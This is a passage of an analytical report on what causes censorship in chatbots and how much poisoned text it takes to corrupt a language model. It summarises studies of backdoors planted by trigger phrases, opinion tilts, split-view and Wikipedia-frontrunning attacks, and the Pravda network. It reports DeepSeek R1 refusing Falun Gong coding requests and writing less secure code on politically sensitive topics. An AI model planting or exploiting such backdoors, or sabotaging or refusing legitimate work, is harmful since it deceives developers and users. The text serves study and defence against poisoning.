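In the test described earlier, the Oversight Board found that American models also refuse some political requests outright. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that American models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic leaders. Developers' caution about local law could explain the difference.

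### What causes the censorship?

Censorship can enter a chatbot through its pretraining data, its post-training, or a filter the company places around the finished model. Researchers can partly separate these causes.

Filters are the easiest source of censorship to isolate, because a researcher can download an open-weight model, run it on a private computer and compare its answers with those on the company's website. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B this way, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. The official web version was much stricter, so most of QwQ's censorship must have come from the service. R1 censored its answers even on private computers, so at least some of its censorship is in the weights.

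Other researchers observed the filters by intercepting traffic between Chinese chatbots and their users. Conference Intel's summary of their paper, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, says that some services sent nearly complete answers to the user's device and then hid them. The model had produced these answers, and a separate program removed them from the screen.

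Researchers separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the chatbot made from it. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven families of small open-weight models. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries and reversed the question, which removed any preference for the first answer listed.

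The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China. The chatbot version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Telling the chatbot to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference but did not remove it. Since both versions had the same pretraining, the change appeared during post-training.

In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction its developer's nationality would suggest. The three Western developers' models, for example, became less favourable to China. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model. With only seven families, six matches could easily occur by chance. A model's country of origin also does not reliably predict the opinions it expresses, since only Qwen, of the four Chinese chatbots, ended up clearly favouring China.

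The experiment can't fully support the claim in the paper's title. The scenarios excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where Chinese developers' preferences are probably strongest. A base model also isn't specifically trained to answer multiple-choice questions, so it may have a bias that this format doesn't reveal. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish creating a bias from making an existing one visible.

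*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the chatbot version's internal activity on harmless text. The imitation carried over to most other subjects but failed sharply on sensitive questions about China. The same procedure did not produce this failure in a pair of Llama 2 models. This again suggests that post-training changed Qwen2.5 in a way specific to those subjects, though not that anyone did so deliberately.

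DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as its general-purpose chatbot, V3, yet V3 censored only 13.4% of the questions that R1 had censored. When Naseh and colleagues prompted R1 to begin with its usual reasoning, it gave full answers to 97.9% of those questions. Its answers were not always accurate, but R1 could not have discussed these subjects at such length if its training corpus had omitted them entirely.

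Very little post-training data can make a model censor a topic. The same team further trained a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell.

Pan and Xu tested the role of training data by comparing languages. If censored Chinese text caused the refusals, the models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The comparison can't rule out an effect of pretraining, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another.

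Regulation may have increased refusals, since ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, and one model can't show which of these mattered. A better clue comes from the Chinese regulator's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign. The regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and tightened its rules for web crawling, while 360 had improved its blocking of political content. Officials were evidently pressing companies to change both their data and their filters, so an auditor should expect to find more than one cause of censorship.

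Most refusals and stock answers in Chinese models seem to come from post-training and filters rather than pretraining data. The evidence for pretraining data as a cause is stronger for subtle slants, particularly in American models, and for gaps in knowledge that persist when a model tries to answer.

State-curated data could still contribute to the censorship, because post-training uses data too. R1's stock answers read much like the official answers that People's Daily Online writes by hand. A developer could have trained on such a collection, written its own, or copied the style from another model, but developers don't publish enough of their post-training data for outsiders to tell which. None of these audits traces an answer to a particular official corpus, so any percentage of censorship attributed to state-curated data would be a guess.

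### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a November 2025 report by the security company CrowdStrike, found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, an effect that tests of political questions are not designed to detect.

The researchers tested R1 on 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in the background, such as who the customer was, and ran each combination five times. They rated the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Without the added background, 19% of the programs had severe flaws. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

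CrowdStrike describes the increase as up to 50%. The Tibet figure is a relative rise of 43%, or about eight percentage points. Each variation produced 250 programs, from five runs of 50 tasks, so the difference is roughly 20 extra flawed programs. With 121 variations, a few would look bad by chance, and an "up to" figure highlights the worst of them. CrowdStrike cautions that the words lower security on average over many requests but do not make every program insecure.

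R1 also refused 45% of coding requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, even though its written reasoning contained a plan for a valid answer. This result is harder to attribute to chance, and it resembles the findings of the political audits, in which the model could do the task but declined.

The insecure code could have several causes. Post-training on the party line might have given the model hostile associations with these groups that affected its code, much as narrow training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. Pretraining text that denounces the groups might have had the same effect. DeepSeek might also have trained the model to sabotage certain customers, but the results can be explained without that, and a developer with this aim would probably want an effect larger than eight points.

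The words might also just be distracting, since a mention of Tibet is irrelevant to a programming task and irrelevant details can make a model perform worse. CrowdStrike's design partly addresses this possibility, because the researchers also used ordinary background details and compared R1 with other leading models, as Uren (2025) explains in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. To separate the remaining explanations, someone would need to repeat the tasks on V3, which shares R1's base model but censors much less.

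## How much poisoned text does it take to corrupt a model?

Auditors can rarely trace a finished model's strange answer to particular documents. In poisoning experiments, researchers plant the text themselves, train one model with it and another without it, and compare the two, so they can measure how much text an attacker would need. The amount depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and on how much other text contradicts the planted material.

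### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose a developer intends to train on *n* documents and an attacker adds *k* more. Training on the intended documents alone would produce a clean model, and training on all of them produces a poisoned one. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

- On the inputs that the attacker cares about, the poisoned model shows the target behaviour much more often than the clean model would.
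- On all other inputs, the two models perform about equally well.

The second condition keeps the developer from noticing. The count of poisoned documents is *k*, and their share is *k* / (*n* + *k*). These measures can make the same attack look very different, since 250 documents are a quarter of a set of 1,000 but only 0.000025% of a set of a billion.

A backdoor targets inputs that contain the trigger. An attempt to shift the model's beliefs or opinions targets all questions on a subject, because the attacker wants ordinary users to get the false or slanted answer without typing anything special. An attacker could also try to make the model worse at everything, which would not meet the second condition.

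Making a model worse overall probably takes the most poisoned text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared the perplexity of poisoned models with that of clean models of the same design. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text badly. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed Δ = *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poison's share of the training data. Both *C* and *a* changed with the model's size and the length of training.

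They also proved that if the training objective changes smoothly with the share of poison, *a* should normally equal 2. A tenth as much poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in real text. The damage depends on the poison's share whatever the exponent, so a few hundred documents among billions would presumably do no noticeable harm of this kind.

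### The older assumption

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. If clean text dilutes poison, ten times as much clean text should require ten times as much poison. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues let their simulated attacker control 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place.

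A medical study showed that a much smaller percentage could be enough. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a popular open dataset, with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. The attack therefore met both conditions without needing a trigger.

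As with a state corpus, the share of text on each subject matters more than the share of the whole dataset. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and the names of specific medicines are among the least common. The same amount of misinformation would therefore make up a far larger share of the text about a rarely mentioned medicine than of the text about strokes.

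Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, but almost one in five passages it flagged were harmless. A similar filter for politics would be harder to build, because no neutral database lists the correct answers to most political disputes.

### The 250-document experiments

The figure of 250 documents in the Torvanian example comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), which tested the percentage assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common guideline for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double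 that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each.

The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document combined ordinary text with the trigger followed by random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

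The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was just as effective on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's data, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

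The backdoors also made a large model and a small one begin to produce gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents, even though the large one had by then trained on far more clean text.

Gibberish is a crude target, since the model only has to break down, so the team also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved halfway point. The share of poison varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In a related run, a poisoned model's scores on eight benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

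The pattern held in fine-tuning too. The attacker wanted Llama 3.1 8B, a chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Souly and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples into sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Based on a curve they fitted to the results, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate in the smallest set and about 34 in the largest. They warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well, so these numbers are rough.

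They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch languages. This took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, again with sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But when they multiplied the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, by 16, the number needed fell from 90 to 20. The number therefore depends on training settings that an outside attacker wouldn't know.

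The 250 figure may not hold for other attacks or larger models. The team tested only three counts of poisoned documents when training from scratch, so the minimum for gibberish lies between 100 and 250. Souly and colleagues note that they studied only a few simple behaviours, that more complex ones might take more data, and that they did not establish whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Their largest training set was also small by current standards; the Swiss model Apertus was trained on about 58 times as much text. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

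### A harder behaviour

The closest follow-up in 2026 used smaller models but a more complex target behavior. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command the attacker had chosen.

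At a poison share of 0.1%, the result depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary string that might occur in a user's own request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string, the rate was 10.5%. In a single run with the rare string and only 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%.

That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, and the backdoor barely worked. But Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so the total amount of poisoned text was similar. Hu and colleagues also tested their agents after several more stages of clean training, while the gibberish test used models that had only been pretrained. The weaker result could come from the harder behaviour, the shorter documents or the extra training, and the experiment can't show which.

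With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the larger models must have learned or retained more from the poison.

### Why count can matter more than share

During training, each batch of text changes the model's weights slightly. A poisoned document shifts them towards linking the trigger with the target behaviour. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to reverse that link directly. More clean text can still weaken it gradually, as the weights change for other reasons. If larger models also learn more from each example, that may offset the extra dilution from their larger training sets.

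Souly and colleagues also found that packing many poisoned examples into the same batch increased the number needed for the backdoor to work, which fits this explanation. They suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate updates to the weights. Fifty poisoned examples in one batch produce only one update, but scattered through the data they produce about fifty.

A planted opinion usually has more text contradicting it. In the Torvanian example, every document that blames the rain or the minister moves the weights away from the rival's story of sabotage. The important measure is the attacker's share of the text on that subject, which is *k* / (*k* + *m*) when *m* documents contradict the *k* planted ones.

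### How much text does it take to tilt an opinion?

The most direct test of planted opinions during pretraining used commercial preferences. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and tested them, without any trigger, on new comparisons between the same companies. Models trained without these passages preferred the favoured company 52% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

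Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training tokens. Their larger models trained on more text, though, so the same share meant more poison. Converting the shares into tokens makes it possible to compare the two explanations:

| Model size (parameters) | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Shift toward the attacker's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | About 260,000 | 9.5 points |
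| 709 million | 0.001% | About 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | About 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | About 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

A tenfold difference in the poisoned share of the training data had little effect when the number of poisoned tokens was about the same. So the number of poisoned tokens may matter more than their share even without a trigger, at least when the model has no strong preference to begin with. The effect levelled off at about 20 points as the amount of poison increased.

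The passages averaged about 38 words, so 280,000 tokens would be between 5,000 and 6,000 passages. The scripted-news experiment by Waight and colleagues was on a similar scale, with 6,400 examples. In these experiments, backdoors took hundreds of documents and tilts took thousands, but much of that difference comes from document length. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained more text than the 5,000 or so passages that shifted the choice of company by about ten points. The clearer difference is that a backdoor gives the attacker near-total control when the trigger appears, while a tilt modestly changes the odds for everyone.

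A political attacker would probably find the task harder than these numbers suggest. Graf and colleagues used only 40 different passages per experiment and repeated them many times, so a developer who removes duplicates might delete most of the copies. Further training on clean examples also removed most of the effect. Few people write articles arguing that Airbus is better than Boeing in every respect, while a disputed border attracts committed writers on both sides.

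In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on a mix of true and false statements about the same 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave false answers 5% to 9% of the time. When half were false, the rate was 27% to 33%, and when 90% or more were false, it was above 55%.

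This experiment varied the share of false statements while keeping the amount of text the same, so it shows that share matters when documents disagree. It also suggests that what a model already knows offers some protection, since an even split produced false answers less than a third of the time. But when all the new statements were false, the models' preferences began to change visibly after only about 100,000 tokens.

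The amount of opposing text varies widely by subject. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that about 5.4% of documents in the pretraining datasets it examined are politically engaged. In a corpus of a billion documents, that would be 54 million, and a few thousand planted articles would be unlikely to change a model's general political outlook. But perhaps only 300 documents discuss the Torvanian dam. A rival who added another 300 would supply half the documents on the subject, and the model might have learned nothing earlier to offset them.

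| Attacker's aim | What opposes the poison | What seems to predict success | Amount in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model worse at everything | All the clean text | Share of the whole corpus | Larger shares than in backdoor studies |
| Plant a backdoor | Very little, because the trigger is rare | Number of poisoned documents | 250 long documents for gibberish; probably more for complex behaviour |
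| Tilt an opinion that few documents dispute | Little direct contradiction | Number of poisoned tokens | Thousands of short passages for a shift of about ten points |
| Replace a belief that many documents support | Every document that says otherwise | Share of the text on that subject | Half the text for false answers about 30% of the time |

None of these amounts would be an obstacle for a government that supplies its own corpus. China's first basic corpus was more than 100,000 times the size of the poisoned text in the gibberish experiment. The amount matters more for an outsider, who has to get each document past the developer's filters.

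### What should count as a changed belief?

These estimates also depend on how researchers test the model, because the same dose may affect a model's direct answers much more than its decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each fact, such as the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. But when the researchers used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matched training on true statements.

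Direct questions can also understate the damage from poisoned text. The same researchers trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that claimed police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The training data included 100 such passages, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. After this training, 15 of 36 answers about the fires said there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

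Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183. The others kept the story but changed the number, so an auditor searching for the false figure would have missed more than half. In a further test, passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" still produced the arrest claim in 58.3% of answers. This matters because state media can mislead through word choice while getting every figure right. However, the experiment used only one model and one group of claims.

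### When clean text makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean text can strengthen poison instead of diluting it. In fine-tuning experiments on small models, poison that had little or no effect by itself became a working backdoor once they added clean examples of the same kind.

In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model's outputs can carry hidden traces of its habits, which a second model can pick up if both started from the same weights. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. After training on the mixture,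 the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Adding more poisoned text did little to make up for a lack of clean text. Models trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. When the team kept the total at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of them were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

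Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always appear together, so training could link German to either one. They argue that it tends to link German to the task, which hides the effect because the test questions don't involve number lists. In the clean lists, the task also occurs without any trace of German. This makes the name a better predictor of German than the task, so the model learns to respond to the name.

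Adding clean examples can strengthen poison even when the effect doesn't rely on hidden traces. In another experiment, the poison was 600 examples that paired the name Michael with outdated bird names. Qwen3-8B then wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its responses to prompts that mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised that rate to 71.9%. In a third experiment, the poison showed a model cheating on tasks when instructed to satisfy the grader. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but did not change the rate under a normal instruction.

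An attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100 archaic bird names instead of 600, a second model adopted the old-fashioned style only 7.7% of the time. The clean examples also have to closely resemble the poisoned ones, and unrelated text weakened the effect. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters and were poisoned during fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in pretraining, where the text is far more varied.

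If it does, testing a corpus by itself could give false reassurance. A ministry might train a small model on its national corpus, find nothing wrong and certify the data, but a backdoor might still appear when a developer mixed in similar text from elsewhere. The language of a question could even be a natural trigger for state-shaped text. Most of China's official media is in Chinese, and English text about the same events supplies a contrast, so a model might learn to associate the official view with questions in Chinese. That would fit the gap between languages that Waight and colleagues measured, but nobody has tested whether the English text strengthens the slant in Chinese.

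## Could a rival get false or poisoned text into a national corpus?

A rival could probably get false or poisoned text into a national corpus, although no confirmed case is publicly known. In the poisoning experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data, but a rival government would first have to get its text past any checks the curator runs and into a corpus that someone else controls.

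The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that official corpora are safe. A few hundred planted documents are hard to spot among millions, and a ministry that found some might prefer to delete them quietly.

### Where an official corpus is exposed

Every contributor to a corpus gives a rival another way to get text into it. One of the companies that pooled text for China's basic corpus is Zhihu, a site where members of the public answer questions. An attacker might therefore only need to post on Zhihu and hope that the company passes the posts on to the association that runs the corpus. CCI 4.0, the Beijing Academy's collection, draws on more than ten existing datasets, so it could also take in any false or poisoned text that their builders missed.

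Crawled pages are even easier to reach, because anyone can publish one. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Staheli (2026) described a hypothetical attacker who writes ordinary-looking blog posts and forum threads where a developer is likely to collect them. Opponents of AI already do something similar in protest, using tools that feed machine-generated junk to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found pages from such tools in six of Common Crawl's 2026 releases.

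Curators also outsource labelling, in which people or other models grade documents and write sample answers. A contractor who writes sample answers could have a lot of influence, because post-training needs so few answers. In one experiment on DeepSeek-style censorship, 30 censored answers were enough to make a model avoid the subject of Taiwan. As for grading, the Beijing Academy trained one of its filters to imitate an Alibaba model's grades, so any consistent bias in those grades would have affected which documents the filter kept.

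False or poisoned text in a shared corpus reaches every developer who uses it, however it got in. Poisoning each company's private crawl separately would take a rival much more work.

### What a gatekeeper can do

An official curator also has advantages over a company that crawls the open web. It can choose its contributors, check who they are and examine new text before releasing it. If it registers its users, as China's association does, it can warn them about a bad version and issue a corrected one.

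The builders of a national corpus can also employ people who know the language and its propaganda to review sources. For the European model TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues examined the 300 most common web domains in each language and removed sources that were unsafe or full of poor machine translation. In a small language, 300 domains might supply much of the available text. But this kind of review works best against large sources. A rival with only a few hundred documents could spread them across sites too small to be reviewed.

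### Expired web addresses and short-lived edits

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

The first affects datasets that consist of web addresses. Many image collections are too large or legally too risky to share as files, so their builders publish a list of addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains later expire, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset after that. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the builder and the user see different content at the same address.

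The researchers studied ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

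Such small shares can be enough to poison a model. In a simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and recorded requests to them without serving any images. They concluded that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They found no signs of an earlier attack of this kind in the two datasets they searched.

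The second attack, frontrunning, affects sites that anyone can edit. Developers usually train on periodic copies of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Editors remove many malicious changes within minutes, but a change made shortly before an article is copied stays in the copy permanently. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time edits to each one. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into the copies of 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below that figure.

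Smaller languages may be more exposed. Of the 35 other Wikipedias the team studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Corpora in smaller languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Some of this has since been fixed. The maintainers of six datasets now publish checksums, which let a user reject any file that has changed, and the researchers added a matching check to the most popular download tool. Wikimedia acknowledged the timing problem, but the paper records no change to how Wikimedia makes the copies. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no checksums. One was RefinedWeb, from Abu Dhabi's state-funded institute, though its weakness presumably concerns linked images and not the text in the download.

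A corpus that users download as complete files, like China's basic corpus, avoids split-view poisoning after its release because everyone receives the same text. Its builders could still crawl a domain that a rival had bought or a page that a rival had just edited. Carlini and colleagues had no general remedy for web crawls such as Common Crawl, because pages constantly change for innocent reasons and there is no trusted original to compare them with.

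### How much planted text gets through the filters?

An attacker can use comment sections to put text on web pages without owning or buying them. Graf and colleagues, in experiments with company preferences, showed that a few thousand short passages could tilt a model. They also estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. They replaced real comments in saved web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the filters that the Allen Institute uses for its open models.

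Only 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages had a comments section. After those pages were converted to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, the number that produced a simple backdoor in earlier tests. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated commenting. The 190,000 also includes pages without a comments section, which an attacker could skip.

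The filters rejected most pages, but apparently not because of the poison. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. A curator therefore can't rely on a quality filter to detect planted text, even if the filter removes most pages. The pipeline was also designed to keep only English pages, so the rates for a Latvian or Thai corpus could be quite different.

Some types of poisoned text are also harder to remove than others. Some developers have a model rewrite documents before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting therefore offers less protection against propaganda, which consists of readable claims. Attempts to insert poisoned text through online advertisements failed completely, because the advertisements' content did not appear in the text that the crawler collected.

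### Russia's Pravda network

The best-known outside attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

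Few people read the network's articles. One of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The low readership is the main reason to think the articles are meant for machines, but a contractor might also produce millions of unread articles to justify its budget. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark isn't direct evidence of what TigerWeb intends, though.

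NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, phrasing the question about each claim in three ways. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest gave no useful answer. One of the false claims was that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social media platform. When asked why he had done so, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban.

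The 33% figure does not estimate what ordinary users see, because a third of the questions imitated someone trying to produce misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caution. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to articles in the network, and some of the others might have drawn the same claims from elsewhere.

Most importantly for a training corpus, many of the chatbots were connected to web search when the audit tested them. A chatbot can repeat a Pravda article it has just found online even if its training data contained no Pravda text. NewsGuard's evidence on sources comes from retrieval, although the audit's title refers to "infected" tools.

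### Grooming or data voids?

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, disputes that Russia has successfully "groomed" chatbots by flooding the web. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating them to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while questioning the claim, and four answers used such a citation to support disinformation.

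Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that reputable media had not covered. The researchers therefore blame most of the problem on data voids. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for not publishing all its questions or its scoring scheme.

Their results are a good reason to doubt that chatbots routinely spread Pravda's claims, but they are weaker evidence on whether the network is trying to influence chatbots. The researchers expected successful grooming to produce citations across many kinds of questions. Yet a network that set out to influence chatbots would succeed first in data voids, subjects on which nobody else had published anything, so the pattern they found fits both deliberate grooming and a simple lack of other sources. *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation (Maristany de las Casas, 2025),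 notes that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose.

A later test looked only at data voids, in this case claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media barely mention. The Global Disinformation Index, a group that assesses news sites, commissioned questions about these claims for its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71% of its 128.

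| Test | Answers | Questions | Share that repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from ten chatbots | False claims, with a third of the prompts designed to elicit misinformation | 33.55% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from two models | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71%, including answers that questioned the claim |

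The questions and scoring differ too much for these figures to show a rise over time. In GDI's test, an answer could count as repeating a claim even if it warned the reader. Claude questioned or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. If we count only answers that presented the claim as true, the rates fall to about 20% of all of Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's.

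One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes in one attempt and found no evidence of the capture in another.

GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of the 34), and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Blocking known sites may leave copies of their material elsewhere, a problem NewsGuard had warned about with a network that mostly republishes other people's material.

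All of this is about retrieval, where a search company or chatbot developer can block a site and see the effect at once. The concern for a national corpus is whether the same articles are also getting into training data.

### Has propaganda reached training data?

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found about 40,000 articles from Pravda's English site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site provides a directory of its pages, which makes it easy for crawlers to copy.

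Forty thousand pages are a tiny part of an archive that adds roughly two billion items in each release, but they could still make up most of its text on an obscure subject. Whether a model learned from them depends on its developer's filters.

The lab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for memorisation by giving it the start of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the lab couldn't test those and instead used a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.

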